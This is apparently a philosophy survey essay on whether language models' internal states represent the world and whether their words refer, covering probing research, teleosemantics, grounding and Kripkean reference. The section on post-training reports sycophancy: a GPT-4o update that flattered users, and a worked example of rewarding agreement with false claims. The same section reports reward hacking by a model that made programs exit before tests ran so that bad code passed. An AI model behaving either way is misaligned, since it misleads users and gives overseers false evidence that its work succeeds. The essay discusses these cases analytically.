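The bear example is less convincing as a prediction about chatbots, which can now give sensible advice about bears because people who have met bears have written about it. The octopus failed partly because it had heard only two people's conversations. Bender and Koller can answer that good advice does not prove understanding, but their argument then rests on the principle that meaning requires a connection to something outside language, rather than on the octopus's failure. Several philosophers reject that principle or think that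 speakers can inherit the connection from one another.

William Merrill and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form. According to the summary in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), the assertions in a text allow a learner to emulate meaning if the language is transparent in a strong sense. If the same expression can have different values in different contexts, emulation can become uncomputable, which means that no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed. In arithmetic, "2 + 3" has the same value wherever it occurs, whereas "the capital" refers to Madrid in a guide to Spain and to Lisbon in a guide to Portugal.

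English is clearly not transparent in this sense. But the theorem does not show that emulation is impossible for English, and it is about whether complete success can be guaranteed. A model could fail to reproduce the meanings of some expressions and still have a state that reliably depends on which city is the capital of Spain. So the theorem is a stronger objection to the claim that text is enough to learn a whole language than to the claim that text carries particular facts.

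### Boards and maps inside models

Goldstein and Levinstein take conditions from the leading theories of representation and argue that language models meet them. Three of these conditions concern information, causal influence and structure. The first two resemble the two conditions that Millière and Buckner describe. The third, which only some theories include, requires the relations among representations to mirror the relations among the things represented. On a map, for example, the distances between dots correspond to the distances between towns.

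Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model never received the rules or any depiction of the board, but it learned to produce legal moves. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from the model's activations. The probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

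A probe might have computed the board from a record of the moves, so the researchers also edited the model's activations to match a slightly different board. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a much simpler, linear probe could read the board if it classified pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. This made it less likely that the probe was computing the board itself.

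Othello-GPT is good evidence that training on sequences can produce an internal state that tracks something the sequences don't state and guides the output. However, the link between fact and text is unusually direct in Othello, because a list of moves completely determines the board without anyone having to observe and report it. Text about Spain can be wrong because it depends on people observing and reporting the facts correctly. Goldstein and Levinstein also describe a 2024 experiment by Adam Shai and colleagues that comes closer to the ordinary case. A hidden process generated the training data with some randomness, so the data did not reveal the process's current state with certainty. The model's activations encoded the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

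Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for maps in Llama-2, Meta's 2023 language model. They gave it the names of tens of thousands of places and historical figures, and trained linear probes on its activations to predict the places' coordinates and the people's years of death. For places the probes had not seen, the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the model had learned more than superficial statistics. If M is part of a map on which Madrid lies between Lisbon and Barcelona, that seems to be a reason to think M represents a city rather than a word.

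Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, challenged this conclusion by repeating the analysis with static word vectors, which are much simpler representations. A word's static vector is a list of numbers that summarises which other words it tends to occur with. The vector is the same in every context, and no network processes the name. The table gives some of the results for places. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions explain.

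| Representation | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of static word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Static vector for the place's Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km |

Llama-2 is clearly better at locating places, but the word vectors also do surprisingly well. For example, the names of eastern places have vectors closer to British spellings such as "organising", while western ones are closer to the names of American universities. Barenholtz also found that guessing the average position of a place's country gives an R² of about 0.96. Within a country, even Llama-2 ordered places poorly. When he trained the probes on every continent except one, no representation could locate places on the missing continent.

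It would be a mistake to conclude that the information in these vectors is only about words. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why such patterns arise. In their model, the probability that two place names i and j occur together is

P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(d)

where C is a function that depends only on the distance d between the places. They prove that training on such data will produce vectors from which a linear probe can read the coordinates. The same applies to months and historical years. The researchers even removed every sentence in which two months occur together, and the months kept their circular arrangement. They attribute this to a hidden variable, the time of year, which affects how people use many other words.

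The time of year and the distance between two cities are facts about the world, and word statistics are one way such facts reach a model. So Barenholtz's results do not count against the informational condition, and in a sense they show how easy it is to meet. They do weaken the argument from structure, because reading coordinates from a model does not show that the model has a map it can use. Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack internal models of the world.

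### How coherent the internal models are

Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether models trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan had learned a coherent map of its streets. The models predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but van Duijn and colleagues report that performance collapsed when Vafa's team forced valid but unusual detours. A street map reconstructed from the predictions contained impossible streets and flyovers. In a later study, models learned to predict the orbits of planets without learning anything that generalised as Newton's law of gravity does.

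The training data seems to explain part of the difference from Othello-GPT. An Othello model passed Vafa's tests when trained on random games, but not when trained on championship games. Good players avoid most possible positions, just as taxi drivers avoid most possible routes. Writing about the world is similarly selective, so a model could reliably represent Spain's capital but have only fragments of information about the streets of a small Spanish town.

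More recent work has moved from games to ordinary language, with mixed results. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that even small models can keep track of people and things in natural stories better than human readers do. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tests spatial reasoning about written descriptions of scenes in eight languages. The models' accuracy drops sharply at one level of the test, but people who read the same descriptions scored 0% at that level in every language, which suggests that text is a poor medium for such problems. Failing this kind of test is therefore weak evidence that a system has no model of the scene.

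Having an internal model is also different from using it. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) discusses the possibility that a model builds a representation from its prompt but cannot use it for prediction, and reports that a few worked examples in the prompt can get the model to use it. On Stalnaker's account, a representation that never influences the output could meet the causal condition, but it would not be a belief.

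### What images, search and tools add

The chain described so far ends with the training data, which can be months or years old. Many deployed systems also receive current information, and different sources of it remove different links of the chain.

Search removes the delay, so if Spain moved its capital yesterday, a system that fetches today's news can be in a different state from one that relies on its weights. But people write the news, so it can still contain errors and lies. A photograph of a flooded street in Madrid can make a system's state depend on the flood even if no one has described it. Images also help with the objection about the word "Madrid", since a state that responds to both the word and pictures of the city is not tracking words alone. Some philosophers, including Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, think that text-only models could refer to things even without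 images.

Adding a camera does not guarantee that a system will use it. Xie and Alanwar gave six vision-language models images and text that disagreed. The models relied more on whichever source was more reliable, but they adjusted only 11% to 82% as strongly as an ideal observer would, and many of their answers copied the text. In an experiment with a robot model, the researchers added a visual marker that identified the task in every training image. The model never learned to use the marker, because the verbal instructions already told it what to do.

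Tools can provide a more direct check. Dretske describes a gullible man who believes whatever people tell him, including that there are elephants in someone's backyard. He knows the elephants are there if he goes and sees them, even though his beliefs are generally unreliable. Similarly, a chatbot might repeat a false web page about a computer's files, but it can get the right answer by listing the files. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a file and then finds that it can no longer open that file.

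This contact most clearly helps with the first of the five conditions on belief, because the causal route is shorter and runs through fewer people. It also helps with room for error, since finding that a file is missing can reveal that an earlier state was mistaken. If an agent changes its plan as a result, that is evidence that the state influences action and is integrated with other states. But a camera or a search engine does not give a system desires, so the fourth condition is no easier to meet.

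This contact with the world may also be brief. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that the feedback mostly reaches the model as text in its context, and changes the weights only if developers later train on it. If an agent discovers that a file is gone, a new instance started the next day may have no record of this unless the harness saved a note.

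## Whether training gives internal states the function of representing

Information alone does not settle what a model's internal state is about, and many philosophers think the state's function also matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories, also called teleosemantic, hold that the content of a mental representation depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that use it. If they are right, what a language model's internal states represent depends at least partly on what training made those states for.

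### How functions explain mistakes

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. On the usual account, this is because past hearts helped animals to survive by pumping and not by thumping, which is why animals still have hearts. A heart that stops pumping keeps its function and fails to perform it. Teleosemantics explains false representations in the same way. Roughly, a state represents that P if evolution or learning kept it because

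(a) it carried information about P, or

(b) the parts of the system that use it succeeded when P was true.

If the state occurs when P is false, it still has the content that P, so it misrepresents. Unlike Stalnaker's account, this one does not require defining optimal conditions.

The two clauses reflect a disagreement between Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander. Millikan emphasises the users of a representation. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. Neander emphasises what a state is supposed to respond to. A frog's visual system evolved to respond to small, dark, moving things, so on her account the frog's state represents something like that. On Millikan's account it represents food, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when they swallowed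 some. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake according to Millikan, but not according to Neander.

In his later work, Dretske applied the idea to learning. Suppose a rat learns to press a bar when it hears a tone, because doing so brings food. A state in its brain already indicated the tone before the rat learned this. Learning connects that state to the pressing because it indicates the tone, and this gives the state the function of indicating the tone. Dretske's version suits machines better than a purely evolutionary one. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that theories based only on evolutionary history will struggle with language models, which did not evolve.

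### The Vector Grounding Problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have meaning in themselves, and not just for the people who read them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raise the same question about language models, which process vectors instead of symbols. They distinguish five things that people call grounding:

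- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about, as "Madrid" is connected to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to representations of perception and movement, as "football" might be connected to the feel of kicking a ball.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, as "bachelor" is connected to "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is what speakers do when they work out a shared understanding, for example by asking what someone meant.
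- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of knowledge, such as the medical rules in MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing blood infections.

They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem. A mental image of a football must be about footballs before it can help the word "football" be about them, and the same is true of database entries and the thoughts of two people in conversation. Logical words such as "and" may be an exception, since their meaning may consist entirely of the inferences they allow.

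Cojocariu (2023) objects in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* that this approach starts in the wrong place. A cat tracking a mouse is already connected to the mouse without any language, and a child who learns the word "cat" attaches it to earlier experiences of cats. Coelho Mollo and Millière's own example suggests a reply. Most people have never had contact with enriched uranium, but they can think and talk about it because they learned about it from others. Cojocariu could answer that these people have had contact with many other things, whereas a text-only model has had contact with none.

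Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. They think text written by people is enough to meet the first condition, so their case depends on the second. In their view, a state that meets both conditions represents something, but the model may still not understand or believe anything.

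### What pretraining selects for

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting "Sydney" wherever a writer has wrongly called it Australia's capital. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, notes that this training does not penalise false outputs for being false. So after pretraining alone, it is hard to see why the model's sentences would have the function of being true.

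The internal states that produce a model's sentences may still have functions of their own. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from the ultimate functions it performs by predicting tokens. Each fact can be described in many ways, so a model that memorised every sentence about Spanish ministries, embassies and royal weddings would need much more capacity than one with a single state for Spain's capital that it could use in all of them. They tentatively argue that training therefore favours states that track the facts the text describes, but only in limited domains such as games, where strict rules connect the text to the facts. Their main example is Othello-GPT's states for the squares of the board.

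The function of the state for Spain's capital may still be only to track what people write, since the state would have helped prediction just as much if they were all wrong about the capital. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, also doubts that predicting missing words can give a state a function that involves the world.

A defender can compare the model's state to the frog's detector. Evolution kept the detector because it helped frogs reproduce, but nobody thinks it represents offspring. The detector helped by enabling frogs to catch food. In the same way, a model's state could help predict text by tracking the capital.

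This works well for Othello, where the games in the training data follow the rules and the model predicts legal moves by tracking the board. It works less well for the capital of Spain. A state that tracked "the city people call the capital" would have improved predictions at least as much as one that tracked the capital, and more on texts that repeat a common mistake. According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to teleosemantics in general is that functions are too indeterminate to settle exactly what a state represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such worries are misguided if theories of representation are scientific explanations. But the choice between the two candidates matters here because it determines whether the model is mistaken when everyone else is.

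A prompt might also give internal states the function of representing for a short time. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 some colour names with their numerical codes and asked for the codes of other colours. Success depended on what the colours are like. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the model adjusts its activations to a task like this much as training adjusts weights, although what it learns is lost when the context ends.

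### What post-training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière's more straightforward argument is about post-training. In their simple case, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to make the chosen answers more probable. If the judges choose "Canberra" over "Sydney" because Canberra is the capital, training strengthens the states that led to "Canberra" because they carried information about the capital. The standard for success now depends on facts about Australia and not just on text. The model can still make mistakes, as the beavers do, because a state can have a function without performing it reliably.

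Grindrod finds it odd that post-training, a "relatively marginal procedure", should make the difference between meaning and its absence, when pretraining is what makes language models so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, and that many simple organisms have states with content. Biological traits can also gain new functions after they first appear. Feathers probably first helped dinosaurs keep warm, and selection later kept them in birds because they helped with flight. Pretraining could likewise create a state that post-training then keeps for a new reason. But Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict the argument to domains where post-training emphasised accuracy. A model's states for village populations may never have received feedback on accuracy, unless training also strengthened a general mechanism for recalling facts.

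Cojocariu raises a different problem, which is that a model is connected to the world only through its raters. A frog with a bad detector goes hungry, but a model with one only gets a low score from a person. Dog breeding suggests that this need not matter. If a breeder keeps the dogs that find the most birds, their descendants' sense of smell has the function of finding birds, even though a person made every choice. It would not have that function if the breeder chose dogs for their looks. The function therefore depends on the basis for the person's choices, which varies between kinds of training, as the mistake about Sydney illustrates.

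| Kind of training | What earns a reward | When "Sydney" would earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Predicting the next token | When the writer wrote "Sydney" |
| Imitating good answers | Matching an example | When the example contains the mistake |
| Approval by raters | Giving the answer they prefer | When they believe it or like hearing it |
| Checked answers | Matching an answer key | When the key is wrong |
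| Success at a task | Getting a result, such as a tour of the Australian parliament | When the mistake does not affect the result |

### Why pictures and robot bodies are not enough

These arguments imply that a model could represent things in the world without images or a body. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that images and a body are not sufficient. CLIP, a 2021 model from OpenAI, was trained to match images with their captions, and they see no obvious reason why rewarding correct matches would favour states that track anything beyond what the matching requires. This is a little surprising given their view of Othello-GPT. If tracking the board is the efficient way to predict moves, tracking dogs could be the efficient way to match pictures of dogs with captions about them.

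Their robot example is more convincing. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps that a robot can carry out. But nobody trained the language model further on whether the robot succeeded. Its states have the same history as they did before the model was connected to the robot, so they have the same functions.

In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss newer robotic systems that learn differently, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and records of movements. At least some of the states in these systems persist because they help the system choose actions that succeed. This history could support attributing belief as well as content, since on Stalnaker's account a belief has to guide action.

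### When the approved answer is false

The argument from post-training depends on raters rewarding true answers. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that the immediate pressure on language models is to produce plausible or pleasant continuations, not true ones. Researchers call a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear "sycophancy." If training selects for approval, a model's states might have the function of tracking what people like.

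The same training questions can favor telling the truth or agreeing with confident users, depending on who or what scores the answers. Suppose a user writes, "I'm sure the capital of Australia is Sydney. Please confirm it for my quiz." The true answer is Canberra, but the user would be happier with a yes. Consider post-training on 100 questions about capitals. In 80 of them, the user expresses no opinion and the raters prefer the true answer. In the other 20, the user is confidently wrong, and the raters prefer agreement in 14 cases and the true answer in 6. A model that always tells the truth wins approval 86 times, while one that agrees with confident users and otherwise tells the truth wins it 94 times. If a program checked the answers against an atlas instead, the truthful model would score 100 and the agreeable one 80.

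If the function of the agreeable model's answers is to win approval, then "Yes, it's Sydney" has fulfilled that function, even though the English sentence is false. This is a serious problem for the view that chatbots' outputs have what Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn call descriptive functions.

The consequences for the model's internal states are less clear. The agreeable model still has to answer the other 80 questions correctly, so it needs states that track capitals and another that registers a user's confidence. Training would keep the states for capitals because they carry information about capitals. The system would then represent that Canberra is Australia's capital while saying that Sydney is. So sycophancy in the output does not show that nothing inside the model has the function of tracking the truth. The objection is much stronger where raters cannot tell true answers from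 false ones, as with a long argument about an obscure point of law. If they always prefer whatever sounds convincing, training on their approval does not favor states that track anything else.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Changing what training rewarded seems to have changed the model's behaviour within a single update, much as we would expect from the example of the capitals.

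When a program can check a model's answers, the reward need not depend on pleasing anyone. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported on a model trained mainly by rewarding correct final answers to maths problems and code that passed tests. Its accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. This is a good case for teleosemantics, because training kept whatever led to correct answers. But it doesn't directly support the claim that a state has the function of representing Spain's capital, since such a state is of little use in algebra. A model can also exploit flaws in the checker. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers described a model that learned during training to make programs exit before all the tests had run, so that bad code passed. Strictly, the training had selected for passing the tests, and writing working code was only one way to do that.

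### Whether gradient descent is a kind of selection

All of this assumes that training is the kind of process that can create functions. Natural selection works on a population whose members vary at random, and some of them leave more offspring than others. Training by gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single network. It changes each weight w according to the rule

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

where L is the error, ∂L/∂w measures how the error would change if the weight increased slightly, and η sets the size of the step. No networks compete, and the algorithm calculates the direction of each change instead of leaving it to chance. Goldstein and Levinstein, who compare training to artificial selection, acknowledge this last difference.

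According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleosemanticists usually allow functions to come from natural selection or "some other similar process". Dretske's rat, for example, acquired a new function without having any offspring. On these views, a state's function depends on why the state persists. If gradient descent strengthens the connections that produce a state because the state reduced the error, then the state's effects explain why it persists, as pumping explains why hearts persist. Philosophers who require selection among competing variants will not accept this reply.

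Reinforcement learning, the method behind much of post-training, comes closer to meeting that demand. In one common version, the model produces several answers to the same question, and the algorithm makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to

rᵢ − r̄

where rᵢ is the answer's reward and r̄ is the average for the group. Suppose that three of eight answers say "Canberra" and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.375, so the algorithm pushes each "Canberra" answer up in proportion to 0.625 and each of the others down in proportion to 0.375. The answers vary partly at random, and the more successful ones become more common. However, the competition is between answers. It takes further evidence to show that a particular internal state was responsible for the successful ones and did not just accompany them, like the thumping of a heart.

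The emphasis on history has the odd consequence that two identical networks can differ in whether their states represent anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. It would give the same answers, but they say that its states would represent nothing, because no selection gave them functions. They add that even brief training could start to give those states functions. The case resembles Swampman, a perfect copy of a person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. *The Concept of Representation in ML* reports that the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts the parallel conclusion that Swampman would not have settled representational content at first.

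Anyone who finds this implausible has a reason to prefer a theory based on what a system can do now. Those who accept it need more than a model's weights to determine what the model represents. They also need to know which answers its training rewarded and why, and companies rarely publish those records in full.

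## How a model's words could refer through earlier speakers

On the theories discussed so far, a model's internal state is about Madrid only if it carries information about the city or has the function of doing so. A word may refer to the city without meeting either condition, because anyone who learns a name takes over a reference that other speakers have already established. According to externalism about reference, what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind, such as the word's history. If externalists are right, the word "Madrid" in a chatbot's answer could refer to Madrid through earlier speakers' use of the name, even if nothing inside the model represents the city.

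### Referring to things we cannot identify

Descriptivists, as Koch explains in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, think that competent speakers associate a name with a description, and that the name refers to whatever the description uniquely fits. Koch thinks this would be a problem for language models, because it is hard to see how a model trained on text could work out which of its many facts about Barack Obama belong to the meaning of his name.

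In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke argued that people often refer to things they cannot describe correctly. Suppose someone's only belief about Albert Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb. When this person says "Einstein invented the bomb," they say something false about Einstein. Descriptivism, the view that a name refers to whatever fits the speaker's description, would instead imply that "Einstein" here refers to whoever really invented the bomb, and that the sentence is true.

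Kripke's alternative is that a name refers through a chain of communication. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, and the name spreads from one speaker to the next. Someone who hears of Richard Feynman in a marketplace can refer to him even if they can't tell him apart from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist.

Hilary Putnam made a similar point about words for kinds of things. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" still refers to beeches when they use it. Putnam explained this by a division of linguistic labour. Some people in the community can identify beeches, and when everyone else uses the word, it refers to whatever those experts count as a beech.

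Putnam also imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". He concluded that they still referred to different liquids, because each community had learned the word from the liquid around it.

Descriptivists can reply that even the most ignorant speaker associates "Einstein" with a description such as "the person my community calls Einstein". But that description fits someone only if the community's use of the name already refers to him. So the reply does not restore the requirement that each speaker can identify Einstein independently.

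### One sentence about Peano

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply these ideas to language models. They imagine Luke, who is taking a logic class and has read just one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which states that he proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He has said something false about Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved it. They also imagine ants that happen to trace the same words in the sand, without saying anything.

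Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel. Unlike the ants, though, Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Suppose a language model learns from the same sentence and then produces it. Luke can refer to Peano without having had contact with him, so the model's lack of contact cannot by itself prevent its word from referring.

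Mandelkern and Linzen reply to Bender and Koller's octopus argument that the strings in training data have histories, which can determine what the words refer to even if the model has no access to them. Luke is wrong about the history of his own word, which he thinks leads back to the person who proved incompleteness. The reply assumes externalism, which Baggio and Murphy oppose in an internalist response. It also does not answer all of the octopus argument, because the octopus might not understand "coconut" at all even if its word refers to coconuts.

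Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion is about a model's words, and they do not try to settle whether the model itself refers to anything. Speakers can refer to something different from what their words refer to. In an example of Kripke's, two people see Smith in the distance, mistake him for Jones and say that Jones is raking leaves. The name "Jones" still refers to Jones, although in another sense the speakers are referring to Smith.

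Their argument also depends on the model belonging to the speech community that uses the name, which they leave open. They think appearances favour counting chatbots as members, since chatbots converse in ordinary ways. This is weak evidence, because sceptics already accept that the output looks like ordinary English. If membership required drawing the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", models would have little difficulty, since these are connections between words.

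Mandelkern and Linzen end with the case of Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say Izzy has joined our community and can refer to Peano. But Izzy is human and wants to get out, so a critic can accept him as a member and still exclude a language model.

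### The intention to use a name as others do

Kripke held that a name keeps its reference from one speaker to the next only if the person who receives it intends, on learning it, to use it with the same reference as the person who passed it on. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, their new use refers to the aardvark. Without this requirement, people who talked about the pet would be talking about the emperor. The parrot that squawks "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has presumably formed no such intention, and many philosophers would say the same of a language model.

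Whether a model's words can refer in this way depends largely on how demanding the required intention is. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that Luke needs, at most, an implicit intention to use the name as others do. He does not succeed by intending to refer to whoever fits his beliefs, since that would be Gödel, and he does not need to think about speech communities, since young children use names without doing so. Mandelkern and Linzen do not decide whether a model can have this implicit intention. Someone might argue that intending requires consciousness or goals of one's own, but they warn against asking more of models than of children.

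Koch tries to show that models can refer without any intentions. He argues that people need to intend to use a name as earlier speakers did only when they add it to their vocabulary. After that, they need only not intend to use it differently. The first intention keeps the name's use continuous, and Koch thinks a model's design can do this instead. Developers build models to apply words as the training texts do, and a model without intentions cannot decide to give a name a new use, such as calling an aardvark Napoleon.

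In reply, Green doubts in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* that models use words in the same way as people, because models represent words as vectors and a text-only model cannot look at a beach ball and describe it as red. Koch answers in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that his claim is about what developers built models to do, not about the mechanism. He adds that reference does not require perception, since the point of Kripke's theory is that speakers need not be able to recognise what they name.

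Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, makes a more serious objection. He argues that training uses people's sentences only as data about which words follow which, much as a researcher might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books. The count would be the same whether or not Kant was expressing propositions. Wheeler still thinks that ChatGPT's statements are true or false, because its designers intended it to produce true answers, just as a thermostat's display can be correct because of what its designers intended.

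The comparison with counting goes too far. The number of times Kant wrote "and" carries almost no information about his subject, whereas the patterns a model learns for "Madrid" depend on facts about the city. However, this shows only that information about Madrid reaches the model, not that the model continues the practice of using the name, which Kripke's requirement was meant to guarantee.

### Removing the human details

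In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) respond more radically to the missing intention. They think Kripke described how humans come to refer, and that other systems may do it differently. Their method, which they call anthropocentric abstraction, is to look for a more general pattern of which the human case is one example.

Cappelen and Dever apply this account to SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that rates a woman called Lucie as high risk when she applies for a mortgage. SmartCredit has no intentions and has never pointed at anything, but its programmers labelled many past cases as high or low risk, and training rewarded it for matching those labels. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this training served as a naming ceremony, through which the output came to mean high risk.

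Cappelen and Dever are optimistic about finding a similar substitute for the intention to preserve reference, but they describe some hard cases. In one, a network learns to detect cancer and then keeps adjusting its categories as it processes new patients. It might become better than doctors at detecting cancer, or it might start tracking a different condition or nothing of medical interest. Kripke's theory does not determine when its reports would stop being about cancer. In another case, SmartCredit's programmers mislabel three customers, so its output might mean "high risk" or "high risk or one of these three". Cappelen and Dever would choose between competing theories by asking which gives the system's interpreters the most knowledge.

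A critic can object that if we keep removing details from the human case, we may end up with some other relation and merely call it reference. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge this danger, saying that a theory requiring only some relation to the environment would be too empty to be useful. An example from Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, suggests that Cappelen and Dever's own theory may not avoid it. Suppose a frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a sound just like the English word "rain". People could learn about the weather from the croak, so a theory that assigns whatever meanings maximise interpreters' knowledge would seem to give it linguistic meaning. But the frog is not speaking English, and its croak indicates rain in the way that tree rings indicate a tree's age.

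Cappelen and Dever could answer that nobody trained the frog with labelled examples. That would exclude the croak, but the exclusion would then depend on the system's history rather than on what its interpreters can learn.

### Producers and consumers of a name

Gareth Evans raised a different objection to Kripke, that names can change their reference without anyone intending it. In an example that Cappelen and Dever retell, a youth nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Many years later a stranger settles there, and the older villagers mistake him for Turnip. As they get to know him, most of what they associate with the name comes from him, and eventually the name refers to him.

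In later work, Evans described a naming practice as a body of information that a community associates with a named thing. Producers deal with the thing directly and can add information about it, which consumers draw on when they use the name. For example, everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle".

Grindrod argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that language models are consumers too. They have stored much of the information that goes with a name, as they show when they answer questions about Aristotle and rephrase or expand their answers on request. They depend on people who have dealt with the things named, as we do when we talk about the dead. This describes text-only models better than recent agents. A system that photographs a street in Madrid and publishes a description has gathered information from the street itself, which is closer to what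 producers do.

Evans still thought that a speaker must intend to take part in one naming practice and not another, mainly because many names have several bearers. There is a Madrid in New Mexico, for example. Grindrod suggests that intentions may not be necessary for picking out the right practice, and cites Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events can determine what a word referred to. On this proposal, if the conversation goes on to discuss the Prado, "Madrid" referred to the Spanish city. In the original example, the user's question about Spain has already made this clear.

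### Language models as libraries

Perhaps a model's words can refer without the model joining the speech community. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald develop a version of this idea that they call bibliotechnism, and add that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

They distinguish basic from derivative meaning. The word "Shakespeare" has basic meaning when a biographer writes it and derivative meaning on a photocopy of the page. The photocopied word refers to Shakespeare even if the page blew into a faulty copier and nobody meant to copy it. By the same reasoning, the parrot's "Madrid" could refer to the city.

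But models also write sentences that nobody has written before, and Lederman and Mahowald approach these through simpler programs. A program that copies single words at random from a library would produce words that refer, but if the words happened to form "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the whole sentence would be an accident, like marks the wind makes in sand. A second program replaces names in real sentences with other names. If it produces "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

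Language models, they suggest, preserve a more general feature called intelligibility. A string of words is intelligible in English if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of English. Lederman and Mahowald offer a rough test of whether a model's output depends on this feature of its training data:

1. If the training data were intelligible, would the model reliably produce intelligible text?
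2. If the training data were gibberish, would it produce gibberish?

The answer to both questions seems to be yes. On this account, a new sentence from a chatbot can be meaningful even though the chatbot has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that such a sentence can be meaningful.

### When a model invents a name

Lederman and Mahowald raise a problem for the view they have just defended. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for the person and give some facts about them. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if nobody had called him that before, the name cannot have inherited its reference from the training data.

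In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes them. Nobody could have referred to those parts before, because the picture did not exist yet.

On the standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for a particular thing. If the model has no intentions, a person must supply one. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates.

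| Who might supply the intention | Objection |
|---|---|
| People who rated answers in post-training | Models without this training probably also produce apparently meaningful new names |
| Developers | One team might build a model as a chatbot, and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are |
| The user | The same prompt could come from a random process, with no user |
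| The reader | A reader can also find meaning in marks made by the wind |

Lederman and Mahowald consider the reader the most promising candidate for giving an invented name its reference, but Cappelen and Dever's version of this idea leads to the problem of the frog. If the model has intentions of its own, the difficulty disappears, because it can introduce a name just as people do. Lederman and Mahowald therefore treat invented names as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They add that interpretationists, who attribute such states on the basis of behaviour, can accept this without supposing that models are conscious.

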